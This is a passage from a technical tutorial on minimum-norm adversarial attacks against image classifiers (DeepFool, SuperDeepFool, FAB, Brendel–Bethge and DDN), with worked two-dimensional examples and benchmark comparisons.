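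They also trained the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for five more epochs on adversarial examples. DeepFool's examples raised the measured robustness of the MNIST networks by about 50%. Examples from the fast gradient sign method sometimes lowered robustness, and they raised the test error of the deeper CIFAR-10 network from 11.5% to 21.2%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that these perturbations were too large, since a heavily altered 1 can really turn into a 7. They checked this by doubling and tripling DeepFool's perturbations before training, which also reduced robustness. However, they used DeepFool to measure these gains, and a network trained on one attack's examples may resist that attack better than others.

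Later attacks find shorter perturbations than DeepFool. *AttackBench* scores attacks on a scale where 100 means matching the shortest perturbation that any tested attack found for each image. On CIFAR-10, two implementations of DeepFool scored 40.6 and 32.3, among the five worst ℓ2 results, while the five best attacks all scored above 90. The better implementation used about 500 of the 2,000 queries allowed, because DeepFool stops at the first adversarial example it finds.

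### Two conditions for a shortest perturbation

If we ignore the box constraint and assume a smooth decision boundary, a smallest ℓ2 perturbation ends on the boundary, because otherwise we could shorten it and still cause an error. It is also perpendicular to the boundary, because otherwise we could shorten it by sliding its endpoint along the boundary. The perturbation is therefore parallel to the gradient of the margin at its endpoint.

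An attack that fails either condition has not found the minimum, but meeting both does not prove that it has, because the example's local minimum, at a distance of 1.88, also meets both.

Abdollahpourrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *Revisiting DeepFool*, tested DeepFool against each condition. To test the first, they attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on a ResNet-18 and multiplied every perturbation by factors between 0 and 1. If a perturbation ends on the boundary, shrinking it even slightly should restore the correct classification, so the share of fooled images should fall sharply as soon as the factor drops below 1. It fell sharply only near 0.9. DeepFool's deliberate 2% overshoot is too small to explain this. The likelier cause, as in the example, is that the attack accepts the first misclassified point it reaches, however far past the boundary that is.

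For the second condition, they shortened each perturbation until it ended on the boundary and measured the cosine of its angle to the gradient there. A perturbation perpendicular to the boundary has a cosine of 1. DeepFool averaged 0.89 on LeNet, a small early network, but 0.14 on ResNet-18 and 0.21 on WRN-28-10, a wide residual network. A cosine of 0.89 corresponds to an angle of 27 degrees, and 0.14 to 82 degrees, so on ResNet-18 the perturbations ran almost along the boundary. The shortened DeepFool perturbation in the example has a cosine of 0.92, which is typical of LeNet but much closer to perpendicular than DeepFool gets on larger networks.

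### Projecting the perturbation onto the gradient

SuperDeepFool adds a step to correct the direction. Let r be the perturbation that leads from the original input to DeepFool's endpoint, and let g be the gradient of the margin at that endpoint. The step replaces r by

T(r) = (r·g / ‖g‖₂²) g.

This keeps only the part of r that lies along the gradient. A perturbation already parallel to the gradient stays the same, so the smallest perturbation is a fixed point of T. T shortens any other perturbation, because it multiplies the length by the cosine of the angle between r and g.

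The step is also a hyperplane projection. If DeepFool's endpoint lies exactly on the boundary, T(r) is the vector from the original input to the nearest point on the hyperplane tangent to the boundary at that endpoint. An ordinary DeepFool step projects the current point, which may have moved sideways during earlier steps. The extra step projects the original input instead, using the current point to find the boundary's orientation.

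In the example, DeepFool's perturbation r is (1, 1) and the gradient g at its endpoint is (−1, −3). Their product r·g is −4 and the squared length of g is 10, so the new perturbation is (0.4, 1.2), with a norm of 1.265. It is still too long, because the hyperplane passes through (1, 1), which is beyond the boundary, but the direction is now nearly right. A line search between the original input and the new endpoint finds the boundary at (0.299, 0.897), a distance of 0.945, which is less than 0.03% above the true minimum. The angle between the perturbation and the gradient has fallen from 23 degrees to about 1.

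### The SDF family

Abdollahpourrostam and colleagues write SDF(m, n) for an attack that takes m DeepFool steps, then applies the extra projection n times, and repeats both until the classifier misclassifies the input. Their preferred version, SDF(∞, 1), which they call SDF, runs DeepFool until the label changes and then projects once. If the projection leads back to a correctly classified point, DeepFool starts again from there. With more than two classes, the new label determines which boundary the projection uses. A final line search removes any remaining overshoot.

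They compared several versions on CIFAR-10, measuring the cosines on the two residual networks and the norms on a smaller convolutional one:

| Attack | Cosine, ResNet-18 | Cosine, WRN-28-10 | Median ℓ2 norm, small network | Gradients, small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 14 |
| SDF(1, 1) | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 22 |
| SDF(1, 3) | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 26 |
| SDF(3, 1) | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.11 | 30 |
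| SDF(∞, 1) | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 32 |

SDF reduced the median norm by a third but used a little over twice as many gradients. Its perturbations are still not perpendicular to the boundary, since a cosine of 0.72 means they are 44 degrees from the normal.

Taking more DeepFool steps before the projection helped, but repeating the projection did not. The example suggests why. If we keep projecting after (0.4, 1.2), the perturbation settles at (0.354, 1.213), where it is parallel to the gradient. But this point is well past the boundary, and the gradient there has a different direction from the gradient at the boundary. A line search from there gives 0.947, slightly worse than after a single projection.

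The line search also lets us separate DeepFool's two errors. On an ordinary WRN-28-10, it shortened DeepFool's perturbations from 0.19 to 0.16. SDF reached 0.10 without a line search and 0.09 with one, so most of the gain came from the better direction. On three adversarially trained networks, the line search shortened DeepFool's perturbations by 15% to 19%, and SDF's were 8% to 35% shorter still.

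A low cosine shows that DeepFool's perturbation points in the wrong direction, but it doesn't measure how much shorter the perturbation could be. If the boundary were flat, a cosine of 0.21 would mean that the nearest boundary point was only a fifth as far away as DeepFool's endpoint. SDF's perturbations were more than half as long as the shortened DeepFool ones, so the boundary evidently bends over such distances.

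### What the convergence results guarantee

Abdollahpourrostam and colleagues prove results about the parts of SDF but not about the whole attack. The first result gives conditions under which the DeepFool updates, with two classes, converge to a point on the boundary. A ball of radius ε around the original input must contain a boundary point, and inside the ball the gradient must have length at least ζ and change by at most L per unit of distance. The radius ε must also be smaller than ζ²/L².

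That condition is strict. In the example, L is 2 and the gradient's length falls to 1 inside any ball that reaches the boundary, so the result would require a radius below 0.25, but the boundary is 0.945 away. The updates still converge if we let them continue past (1, 1). They approach (0.887, 0.668), a boundary point at a distance of 1.110, which is farther than the point we reached by shrinking the perturbation along its ray. Convergence to the boundary therefore does not imply convergence to its nearest point. It also does not determine where DeepFool will stop in practice, because the attack ends at the first misclassified point.

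The second result is that applying T repeatedly either makes the perturbation parallel to the gradient or shrinks it to zero. Each application multiplies the perturbation's length by the cosine of its angle to the gradient, so the length goes to zero unless the angle does. A zero perturbation is useless to an attacker, and a parallel one may end on either side of the boundary.

A third result shows that for any positive angle, however small, there is a distance from the boundary within which the gradient's direction differs by less than that angle from its direction at the nearest boundary point. This justifies running DeepFool before the projection, so that the projection uses a gradient from near the boundary. But the theorem gives no practical way to compute the distance for a real network, and the attack has no local guarantee once the two steps alternate.

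### Comparisons with other attacks

Abdollahpourrostam and colleagues compared SDF with five other minimum-norm attacks, using 1,000 random images from each of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They ran DDN, ALMA, FAB and the Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) with both 100 and 1,000 iterations and kept the better result. Each entry below gives the median ℓ2 norm, with the number of gradients in brackets. An attack with one forward and one backward pass per iteration uses twice as many queries as the number in brackets, because they count only gradients.

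| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDF | 0.09 (25) | 0.65 (46) | 0.09 (37) | 0.80 (49) |
| ALMA | 0.10 (100) | 0.68 (100) | 0.10 (100) | 0.85 (100) |
| FAB | 0.11 (100) | 0.77 (210) | 0.10 (900) | 0.81 (900) |
| FMN | 0.11 (100) | 0.81 (100) | 0.10 (1,000) | 0.82 (1,000) |
| DDN | 0.13 (100) | 0.73 (100) | 0.17 (1,000) | 1.10 (1,000) |
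| Carlini–Wagner | 0.12 (90,000) | not reported | 0.21 (82,667) | 1.17 (52,000) |

SDF had the smallest median on all four networks. Its lead over the next best attack was only 0.01 on three of them, and the medians have no error bars, so the evidence that it is more accurate is weak. The saving in computation is much clearer. On the ordinary ImageNet network, a ResNet-50, SDF needed 37 gradients and ALMA needed 100. SDF was also faster on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, taking 0.48 seconds, compared with 1.42 for FMN, 1.71 for ALMA and 734.8 for Carlini–Wagner.

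The hardest case was the MNIST network trained for provable robustness. SDF reached a median perturbation norm of 1.37 with 52 gradients. ALMA's median was about 8% smaller, at 1.26, but it used 1,000 gradients, roughly twenty times as many. With 100 iterations, ALMA's median was 4.96. FMN's median of 1.34 was also slightly smaller than SDF's, but FMN failed on 11% of images.

The DDN result on this network is doubtful. Abdollahpourrostam and colleagues report a median of 1.97 for DDN after 1,000 iterations, which is worse than the 1.46 they report after 100. Rony, Granger and colleagues had found 0.97 on what appears to be the same network, which would make DDN much better than both ALMA and SDF.

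On an ordinary MNIST network, all the attacks found perturbations with a median norm between 1.34 and 1.37, so the choice of attack affected only the compute needed. The choice mattered more on a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, where SDF reached a median of 0.10 with 32 gradients and DeepFool reached 0.29 with 19.

DeepFool's inaccuracy can also distort comparisons between networks. Abdollahpourrostam and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with and without max-pooling, an operation that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. With pooling, the median distance to an adversarial example rose from 0.40 to 0.90 when measured with DeepFool, but only from 0.16 to 0.21 with SDF and from 0.19 to 0.23 with ALMA. Pooling made the network somewhat more robust, but most of the increase measured with DeepFool came from the attack's own errors.

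### Adversarial training with SDF

A fast attack is useful in adversarial training, which needs new adversarial examples for every batch. Abdollahpourrostam and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images for 200 epochs and then on SDF examples for 60 more. They allowed at most six SDF iterations and limited perturbations to an ℓ2 norm of 2.6. Their network was 90.8% accurate on unaltered images, compared with 89.0% for the network that Rony, Hafemann and colleagues had trained with DDN.

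The SDF-trained network was more robust than the DDN-trained one by most measures. SDF found adversarial examples at a median distance of 1.01 for the SDF-trained network and 0.73 for the DDN-trained one. DDN, FAB and ALMA found differences of similar size, so the SDF-trained network had not merely learned to resist SDF. FMN, however, found a median distance of 1.43 for both networks.

Under AutoAttack, the SDF-trained network's lead over the DDN-trained one varied with the perturbation budget and norm. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.3, robust accuracy was 83.1% for the SDF-trained network and 78.1% for the DDN-trained one. At the standard budget of 0.5, the lead shrank to 68.1% against 67.5%. Under ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, it was 38.1% against 29.6%. Neither network was close to the strongest available, since another that Abdollahpourrostam and colleagues tested kept 82.3% at the ℓ2 budget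 of 0.5. They aimed to compare attacks within plain adversarial training, without the extra techniques that the best networks use.

They also measured how quickly the gradient turns by dividing the largest curvature of the network's output by the length of its gradient. This ratio averaged 74 for an ordinary network, 4.3 after adversarial training with DDN and 1.7 after adversarial training with SDF. Hyperplane projections should therefore be more accurate on adversarially trained networks.

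### AutoAttack++

AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, and the targeted version of its improved PGD takes most of the time. Abdollahpourrostam and colleagues replaced that attack with SDF, limited to ten iterations, and called the result AutoAttack++. SDF does not limit the length of its perturbations, so they scale any perturbation longer than ε down to that length. A perturbation that overshot the boundary may still fool the model after scaling, but shortening one that ends exactly on the boundary would normally restore the correct classification.

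They tested AutoAttack++ on four adversarially trained networks and one ordinary one, at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. It cut the average number of gradients on every network, at best from 1,240 to 432. On that network it was also a stronger attack than AutoAttack, lowering robust accuracy from 63.4% to 62.2%. On another it was weaker and left robust accuracy at 68.4% instead of 67.6%, so replacing one of AutoAttack's components can weaken the attack. A safer variant keeps all four original attacks and runs SDF first, so the slower attacks only process the images that SDF fails on. This variant was up to twice as fast as AutoAttack.

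Attacks can also save time by choosing better target classes. Existing attacks usually target the incorrect classes to which the network assigns the highest confidence. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) instead selects targets by assuming that the network is almost linear near the input, much as DeepFool does to find the nearest boundary. The resulting attack ran five times faster than AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. It fooled the networks on every image where AutoAttack succeeded, and on some others.

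### Limits of SDF

SDF is mainly an untargeted ℓ2 attack. Abdollahpourrostam and colleagues adapted it to ℓ∞ by replacing the extra projection with its ℓ∞ counterpart. On two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, this version found median distances of 0.019 and 0.027, compared with 0.024 and 0.035 for FMN. Their targeted version reached a median ℓ2 distance of 0.22 on an ordinary network, compared with 0.24 for FMN and 0.25 for DDN. It did not converge on 1.8% of images, and they could not explain why. They regard both extensions as largely unexplored.

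The user cannot set in advance how much computation SDF will use. DDN or ALMA can run for 100 or 1,000 iterations, depending on the available computation, whereas SDF stops once it finds an adversarial example. Stopping it earlier may leave the user without one, and SDF has no built-in way to use spare queries to shorten a perturbation it has already found.

Like all gradient-based attacks, SDF is also vulnerable to gradient masking, in which a network's gradients are useless to an attack although adversarial examples exist nearby. Masking is harder to work around with SDF than with PGD, where an evaluator who suspects it can change the loss function. SDF has no loss to replace because it takes both its direction and its step length from the geometry of the boundary, and Abdollahpourrostam and colleagues know of no general way to adapt it.

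## The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack: a pull towards the original input

Every DeepFool step starts from the current point, so nothing in the method keeps the total perturbation small. The Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack projects both the current point and the original input onto the linearised boundary, and moves slightly towards the second projection. After finding a misclassified point, it steps back towards the original input and approaches the boundary again, usually at a point closer to that input. Croce and Hein designed the attack for the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

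### Projecting onto a hyperplane inside the box

DeepFool projects onto the hyperplane first and clips to the box afterwards, and clipping can undo part of the step. Suppose the margin is 6 − 3u − 4v, both components must stay between 0 and 1, and the current point is (0.4, 0.9). The ℓ2 projection is (0.544, 1.092), which clipping turns into (0.544, 1). The margin there is still 0.37, so the point has not reached the boundary. The nearest point that lies on the hyperplane and inside the box is (0.667, 1), which needs a larger change in u because v cannot exceed 1.

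FAB computes this joint projection exactly, using a method that *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) gives for the three norms. Under ℓ2, each component moves in proportion to its weight until it reaches the edge of the box. Under ℓ∞, all components with non-zero weight move by the same amount, except those that reach the edge of the box earlier. Under ℓ1, the component with the largest absolute weight moves first, as far as the box allows, then the next largest, and so on until the point reaches the hyperplane.

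In each case only one number is unknown: the factor of proportionality, the common amount, or how far down the list to go. Sorting the components and scanning them once finds it. For d components, the sort makes this take O(d log d) time, which for most networks is little compared with a forward pass.

When the hyperplane does not intersect the box, FAB moves to the corner of the box nearest the hyperplane, leaving any component with zero weight unchanged.

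### One iteration

Let x be the original input and y the current point, with y = x at the start. One iteration of FAB runs as follows:

1. Linearise the boundary with every wrong class at y, and choose the hyperplane nearest to y, as DeepFool does.
2. Project both y and x onto that hyperplane inside the box. Call the results P(y) and P(x).
3. Compute the weight α = min(d / (d + d₀), α_max), where d is the distance from y to P(y) and d₀ is the distance from x to P(x), both in the norm of the attack.
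4. Replace y by (1 − α)(y + η(P(y) − y)) + α(x + η(P(x) − x)), and clip it to the box.
5. If the network misclassifies the new y, store it if it is the closest adversarial point so far. Then replace y by x + β(y − x), which shortens the perturbation.

The factor η is at least 1 and lengthens both projections slightly to help the attack cross the boundary. Croce and Hein set β to 0.9 throughout. They used α_max = 0.1 and η = 1.05 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and α_max = 0.05 and η = 1.3 on Restricted ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They used the same values for all three norms. Like DeepFool, the attack has no step size to choose.

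In the two-dimensional example, we take η = 1, β = 0.9 and α_max = 0.1. In the first iteration, both projections give (1, 1), where DeepFool would stop. FAB stores this point and its distance from the original input, 1.414, then moves back to (0.9, 0.9), which is still adversarial.

The linearised boundary at (0.9, 0.9) is the line u + 2.8v = 2.81. The current point projects onto this line at (0.831, 0.707). The original point projects onto it at (0.318, 0.890), which is almost exactly the true nearest boundary point. The formula for α gives 0.18, which the cap reduces to 0.1, so the mixture is (0.780, 0.725), at a distance of 1.065. This point is adversarial too, so FAB stores it and steps back again. The distance then falls more slowly, to 1.028, 1.006 and 0.990 in the next three iterations. After ten iterations it is 0.956, about 1% above the true minimum of 0.945.

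### Why the pull is weak

Putting all the weight on P(x) would have solved the example in the second iteration. This works here because the boundary curves around the original point, so every tangent line lies on the misclassified side. Projecting the original point onto a tangent line therefore always gives a point that is adversarial or exactly on the boundary.

If the boundary bends the other way, a jump to P(x) can lose nearly all the progress FAB has made. Suppose the margin is 2 + v² − u, so the nearest boundary point is (2, 0), and FAB has reached (2.7, 0.9), where the margin is 0.11. The original point now projects to P(x) = (0.28, −0.51), where the margin is 1.97, almost as high as the 2 at the original point.

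The linearisation is computed at the current point and is reliable only near it, but P(x) can be far away. FAB's weight α is small when the current point is close to the boundary, and here it is 0.085. The mixture is (2.52, 0.74), which stays near the boundary and shortens the perturbation from 2.85 to 2.63. Its margin is still slightly positive (0.026) with η = 1, but with η = 1.3 the step ends just across the boundary.

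### The final search and random restarts

The closest adversarial point that FAB has found usually lies slightly past the boundary. A final search looks for the crossing on the straight line back to the original input. Let m now be the gap between the logit of the true class and that of the class assigned to y, so m(x) is positive and m(y) is negative. If m were linear along the line, then after moving a fraction t of the way from y to x it would equal

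m(y) + t (m(x) − m(y)).

Setting this to zero gives

t = |m(y)| / (|m(y)| + m(x)).

Croce and Hein's printed formula adds the two signed gaps in the denominator, but it should subtract them. This must be a misprint, because in the main example the printed formula would move the point outwards from (1, 1) to (2, 2). The correct formula gives t = 1/3 and moves the point to (0.667, 0.667).

The network is not linear, so FAB repeats the calculation three times. Each new point replaces whichever end of the line has the same classification. In the example, the three points are (0.667, 0.667), (0.727, 0.727) and (0.732, 0.732). They get close to the boundary, but the classifier labels all of them correctly, so the adversarial end stays at (1, 1). This happens whenever the margin curves downwards along the line. Three steps of ordinary bisection would have found an adversarial point at (0.75, 0.75).

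The attack library Torchattacks leaves the final search out, and so does *fab base*, a copy of the FAB code from AutoAttack.

FAB can also restart from random points, whose distance from the original input is half that of the best adversarial example so far. The effect of restarts varies widely between networks. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 100 restarts lowered robust accuracy only from 42.4% to 41.8% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.2. On an MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, they lowered it from 47.0% to 12.2% at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5.

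The code in *fab base* handles restarts differently. It keeps a perturbation only if its norm is within a budget set by the user, and it restarts only on inputs that have no such perturbation yet. This saves time when measuring robust accuracy at one budget. But to get the whole robustness–perturbation curve, the user has to set the budget high, and the restarts then don't shorten perturbations already found.

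### Experiments

Croce and Hein first removed parts of FAB to see what each contributes. On the MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, the pull towards the original input improved on DeepFool even without the backward step. With the backward step, removing the pull (α = 0) weakened the attack, both with one start and with 100 restarts. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.35, robust accuracy was 89.8% under DeepFool, 48.7% under FAB with one start and 23.8% with 100 restarts.

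The main comparison covers three networks each for MNIST and CIFAR-10: one ordinary, one trained against ℓ∞ perturbations and one trained against ℓ2 perturbations. Croce and Hein measured each network's robust accuracy at five budgets per norm. The table gives the average percentage over the 30 cases for each norm.

| Attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAB, 100 restarts | 45.5 | 35.6 | 29.5 |
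| FAB, 10 restarts | 46.2 | 36.4 | 33.3 |
| PGD, 100 restarts | 46.1 | 44.9 | 49.5 |
| DeepFool | 58.8 | 56.1 | – |
| Carlini–Wagner | – | 45.1 | – |
| Linear Region Attack | – | 37.0 | – |
| EAD | – | – | 35.8 |

FAB's lead of more than nine points over PGD and Carlini–Wagner in ℓ2 comes mostly from one network, the MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations. At an ℓ2 budget of 2, that network kept 64.4% accuracy under Carlini–Wagner and 57.8% under PGD, but 0.2% under FAB. Without that network, average accuracy in ℓ2 is 39.6% under FAB, 40.3% under the Linear Region Attack, 40.9% under Carlini–Wagner and 43.0% under PGD. Leaving it out also shrinks FAB's lead over EAD in ℓ1 from 6.3 points to 0.5. FAB still comes first, but on most networks the choice of attack matters far less than it appears to from the table. The Linear Region Attack takes a lot of computation and hardly scales to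 large networks, so it is not a practical alternative.

The average perturbation norms agree with this. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, FAB and Carlini–Wagner both averaged 0.21 in ℓ2, compared with 0.28 for DeepFool. On the MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, FAB averaged 1.12 and Carlini–Wagner 1.76. These averages exclude failed attacks, which makes Carlini–Wagner look better than it was, since it left 46.8% of the images correctly classified even at a budget of 3.

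On Restricted ImageNet, PGD did better than FAB in ℓ2 and ℓ∞, where both attacks had ten restarts. Average robust accuracy was 31.8% under PGD and 33.2% under FAB in ℓ2, and 26.9% and 27.8% in ℓ∞. The gaps are small but consistent, since PGD was the strongest attack in 14 of 15 ℓ2 cases and 13 of 15 ℓ∞ cases. FAB did better in ℓ1, with 38.1% against 40.6% for PGD. Tuning the step size for each norm helped PGD somewhat, but it used the cross-entropy loss, which is not always its best choice.

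FAB needs only one run for all five budgets. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, PGD with 100 restarts took 31,900 seconds for the five budgets, FAB with 100 restarts took 12,093, FAB with ten took 1,209, and Carlini–Wagner took 3,691. FAB with ten restarts was also stronger than Carlini–Wagner and nearly matched PGD in ℓ∞.

### Scale invariance and gradient masking

Multiplying all the logits by the same positive constant changes neither the classifications nor FAB's output. The margin and its gradient are both multiplied by that constant, which cancels in the equation of the hyperplane, in the distance to it and in the fraction t of the final search. Adding the same constant to all the logits has no effect either, because FAB uses only their differences.

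PGD on the cross-entropy loss lacks this property. With two classes, the gradient of the loss is the gradient of the margin m multiplied by −1/(1 + eᵐ). This factor is about 5 × 10⁻⁵ in size at a margin of 10. Multiplying the logits by ten raises the margin to 100 and shrinks the factor to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, close to the smallest positive number that single precision can represent. At slightly larger margins, the computed gradient is exactly zero. PGD can rescale a tiny gradient, but a zero gradient gives it no direction to move in, so the attack stays where it is and the network looks robust.

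This is one form of gradient masking, and a defence can produce it by accident. In *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained networks with a loss that pulls the internal features of each class towards a fixed centre. Because ordinary PGD would be a poor test, they adapted it to attack their loss. On a 32-layer network for CIFAR-10, 50 iterations of the adapted attack left 24.8% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. A gradient-free attack left 37.0% at its strongest setting, and they took this as evidence that the robustness was real.

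Croce and Hein attacked a 110-layer network from the same work, for which Pang and colleagues had reported 31.4% robust accuracy. PGD on the cross-entropy loss left its accuracy at 90.2%, whether the step was a tenth or half of the budget. After Croce and Hein divided the logits by a million, the same attack reduced accuracy to 12.9% with the smaller step and 2.5% with the larger one. FAB reduced the original network's accuracy to 0.3% without any rescaling or tuning. Most of the apparent 90.2% robustness therefore came from the scale of the logits.

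Scale invariance protects FAB against gradients of the wrong size, but the attack still relies on their direction and on the distance that the linearisation predicts. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) report cases where FAB, their own attack, performed poorly. Against a defence by Xiao and colleagues, FAB found no adversarial examples and robust accuracy stayed at 79.3%, while a gradient-free attack reduced it to 20.4%. Against a defence by Chan and colleagues, robust accuracy was 58.1% under FAB and 0.5% under a variant of PGD.

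FAB is also weak against networks with random components, because its perturbations end on or just past the boundary, where a small random change in the classifier can restore the correct answer. On one such network, accuracy was 63.1% under FAB and 11.7% under a variant of PGD.

No single attack is a reliable test of a new defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defences and found that no one strategy would have worked against all of them.

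### The cost of many classes

Like DeepFool, FAB needs the gradient of every logit in each iteration. Croce and Hein count an iteration as two forward passes and one backward pass, but the implementation in Torchattacks runs a separate backward pass for each class. An iteration then takes 12 queries with ten classes and 1,002 with a thousand. Memory use also grows with the number of classes. The extra passes may partly explain why FAB with 100 restarts took 38% as long as PGD at five budgets on CIFAR-10, when Croce and Hein's count implies it should have taken a fifth as long. The projections probably account for some of the difference.

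A targeted version of the attack needs fewer queries when there are many classes. It fixes one wrong class for the whole run and projects onto the boundary with that class, but it accepts any misclassification that results. Each iteration takes three queries, regardless of the number of classes. The attack runs once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, which takes 2,700 queries at 100 iterations per class. A single untargeted run on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, would take about 100,000 queries.

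The targeted version is also usually stronger. On CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein found that it gave lower robust accuracy than five restarts of the untargeted attack in 29 of 32 cases. Most differences were below one percentage point, but the largest was 4.7. This is probably because the linearisation can misidentify the nearest boundary, and fixing the target makes the attack try boundaries it would otherwise skip. On MNIST, however, the untargeted version was stronger on eight of nine networks, by 0.5 to 2.3 points.

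### Following the boundary: the Brendel–Bethge attack

*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) introduces a method, usually called the Brendel–Bethge attack, that starts on the misclassified side of the boundary, often far from the original input. In the paper's experiments, the starting point was the nearest image in the dataset that the network labelled differently. A binary search of at most ten steps finds a boundary point between the two images, and the attack then follows the boundary towards the original input.

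Each step s from the current point y solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖y + s − x‖p
subject to m(y) + g·s = 0, ‖s‖₂² ≤ r, with every component of y + s between 0 and 1,

where g is the gradient of the margin at y. The first constraint places the new point on the linearised boundary. The second keeps it inside a trust region, a ball around the current point within which the linearisation should be accurate. Without the trust region, the solution would be the projection of the original input onto the hyperplane inside the box, the point P(x) to which FAB gives at most a tenth of the weight. Both attacks therefore guard against the same error. FAB averages the distant projection with a nearby one, and Brendel–Bethge limits the length of the step.

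In the main example, suppose the attack starts from (1, 1) and may move by at most 0.2 per step. The binary search finds the boundary at (0.732, 0.732), at a distance of 1.035 from the original point. The next two steps lead to (0.547, 0.807) and (0.359, 0.877), at distances of 0.975 and 0.948. The projection of the original point is then within 0.2, so the third step reaches it at (0.323, 0.888), at a distance of 0.945, which is the true minimum to three decimal places. But if the attack started from the wrong part of the boundary, it would end at the local minimum instead.

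Staying near the boundary makes the gradients more likely to be informative, since a confident network's gradients may be useless far from it. It also means the attack needs no penalty weight or fixed budget, only a size for the trust region. Brendel and colleagues derived fast solvers for the trust-region problem in the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, and report that solving it adds little to the running time.

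The Brendel–Bethge attack was compared with other attacks on six networks, using 1,000 images for each network and giving every attack five repetitions and its best settings. On an MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, its median ℓ2 distance was 1.15, compared with 1.59 for DDN and 3.24 for Carlini–Wagner. The differences were much smaller on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, where the medians were 0.72, 0.73 and 0.75 respectively. On an ordinary ImageNet network under ℓ∞ perturbations, Brendel–Bethge reduced accuracy to 37.0% and PGD reduced it to 51.0%. Brendel–Bethge's ℓ1 perturbations were up to six times smaller than EAD's.

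The ℓ2 version came close to its final result after about 10 to 20 queries, while Carlini–Wagner often needed several hundred iterations. It was also easy to tune. Making the trust region a hundred times larger or smaller than the best value worsened the results by less than 15%, whereas a tenfold error in Carlini–Wagner's learning rate worsened them by almost 50%. Cutting eight settings with five runs each to one setting with one run had a larger effect, worsening results by 15% to 19%, about as much as for PGD and Carlini–Wagner.

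## The Decoupled Direction and Norm attack: a sphere of changing radius

The Decoupled Direction and Norm attack (DDN) keeps the perturbation on a sphere around the original input and turns it towards higher loss. The sphere shrinks slightly after each misclassification and grows slightly after each correct classification, which removes the need for the Carlini–Wagner constant. Unlike DeepFool, FAB and the Brendel–Bethge attack, DDN doesn't use a linear approximation of the boundary to choose where to move. It usually needs no more than 100 iterations.

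### One iteration

DDN starts from δ = 0 with a radius of 1. One iteration runs as follows:

1. Run the network forward and backward on x + δ to obtain its answer and the gradient g of the cross-entropy loss.
2. Rescale g to length α, the step size, and add it to δ.
3. Multiply the radius by 1 − γ if the answer in step 1 was wrong, and by 1 + γ if it was right.
4. Rescale δ so that its length equals the new radius.
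5. Clip x + δ to the box and round every pixel to one of the 256 levels of an ordinary image file.

After the last iteration, the attack returns the shortest adversarial perturbation it has found. The targeted version lowers the loss for a chosen class and counts a perturbation as successful only if the model predicts that class.

Step 2 sets the direction and step 3 sets the norm. The loss contains no norm term, so the attack needs no weight to balance misclassification against norm. The radius update depends only on whether the current point is misclassified, so a narrow misclassification shrinks the radius as much as a confident one.

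This separation makes cross-entropy usable again. In a weighted sum, cross-entropy causes trouble because it grows without limit and its gradient varies hugely in size. DDN avoids both problems by ignoring the value of the loss and rescaling the gradient. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (*Walking on the Edge*, 2019) point out that rescaling only works if the gradient is non-zero, and that cross-entropy is mostly flat where the network classifies correctly. If the computed gradient is exactly zero at the original input, DDN has no direction to start in, just like PGD.

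Step 4 also differs from the projection in PGD, which leaves perturbations inside the ball unchanged. DDN stretches short perturbations as well as shrinking long ones. Suppose the radius has just grown from 1 to 1.05 and the step size is 0.01. The gradient step can lengthen the perturbation to at most 1.01, so the larger radius would have no effect without stretching.

Rony and colleagues' pseudocode differs from their text and diagram in one respect. The pseudocode adds each step to a running sum that it never rescales, so the sum would keep growing and later gradients would barely change its direction. In the text and diagram, each step starts from the rescaled point, and Zhang and colleagues describe the attack that way too.

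### The attack on the two-dimensional example

With two classes, the loss rises fastest in the direction in which the margin falls fastest, which in the example is (1, 1 + 2v). With γ = 0.05 and the step size held at 1, the first six iterations give:

| Iteration | Radius | New point | Margin | Adversarial? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.050 | (0.742, 0.742) | −0.036 | yes |
| 2 | 0.998 | (0.554, 0.829) | −0.072 | yes |
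| 3 | 0.948 | (0.433, 0.843) | 0.013 | no |
| 4 | 0.995 | (0.400, 0.911) | −0.141 | yes |
| 5 | 0.945 | (0.348, 0.879) | 0.001 | no |
| 6 | 0.993 | (0.352, 0.928) | −0.141 | yes |

The first iteration increases the radius because the network classifies the original input correctly. The step moves the point to (0.707, 0.707), and rescaling the perturbation to norm 1.05 pushes the point just across the boundary. There, the gradient is at 68 degrees to the u axis and the perturbation is at 45 degrees. Because the step and the radius are both about 1, the new perturbation falls roughly halfway between these angles, at 56 degrees. The third iteration turns it to 63 degrees, closer to the true nearest point at 70 degrees.

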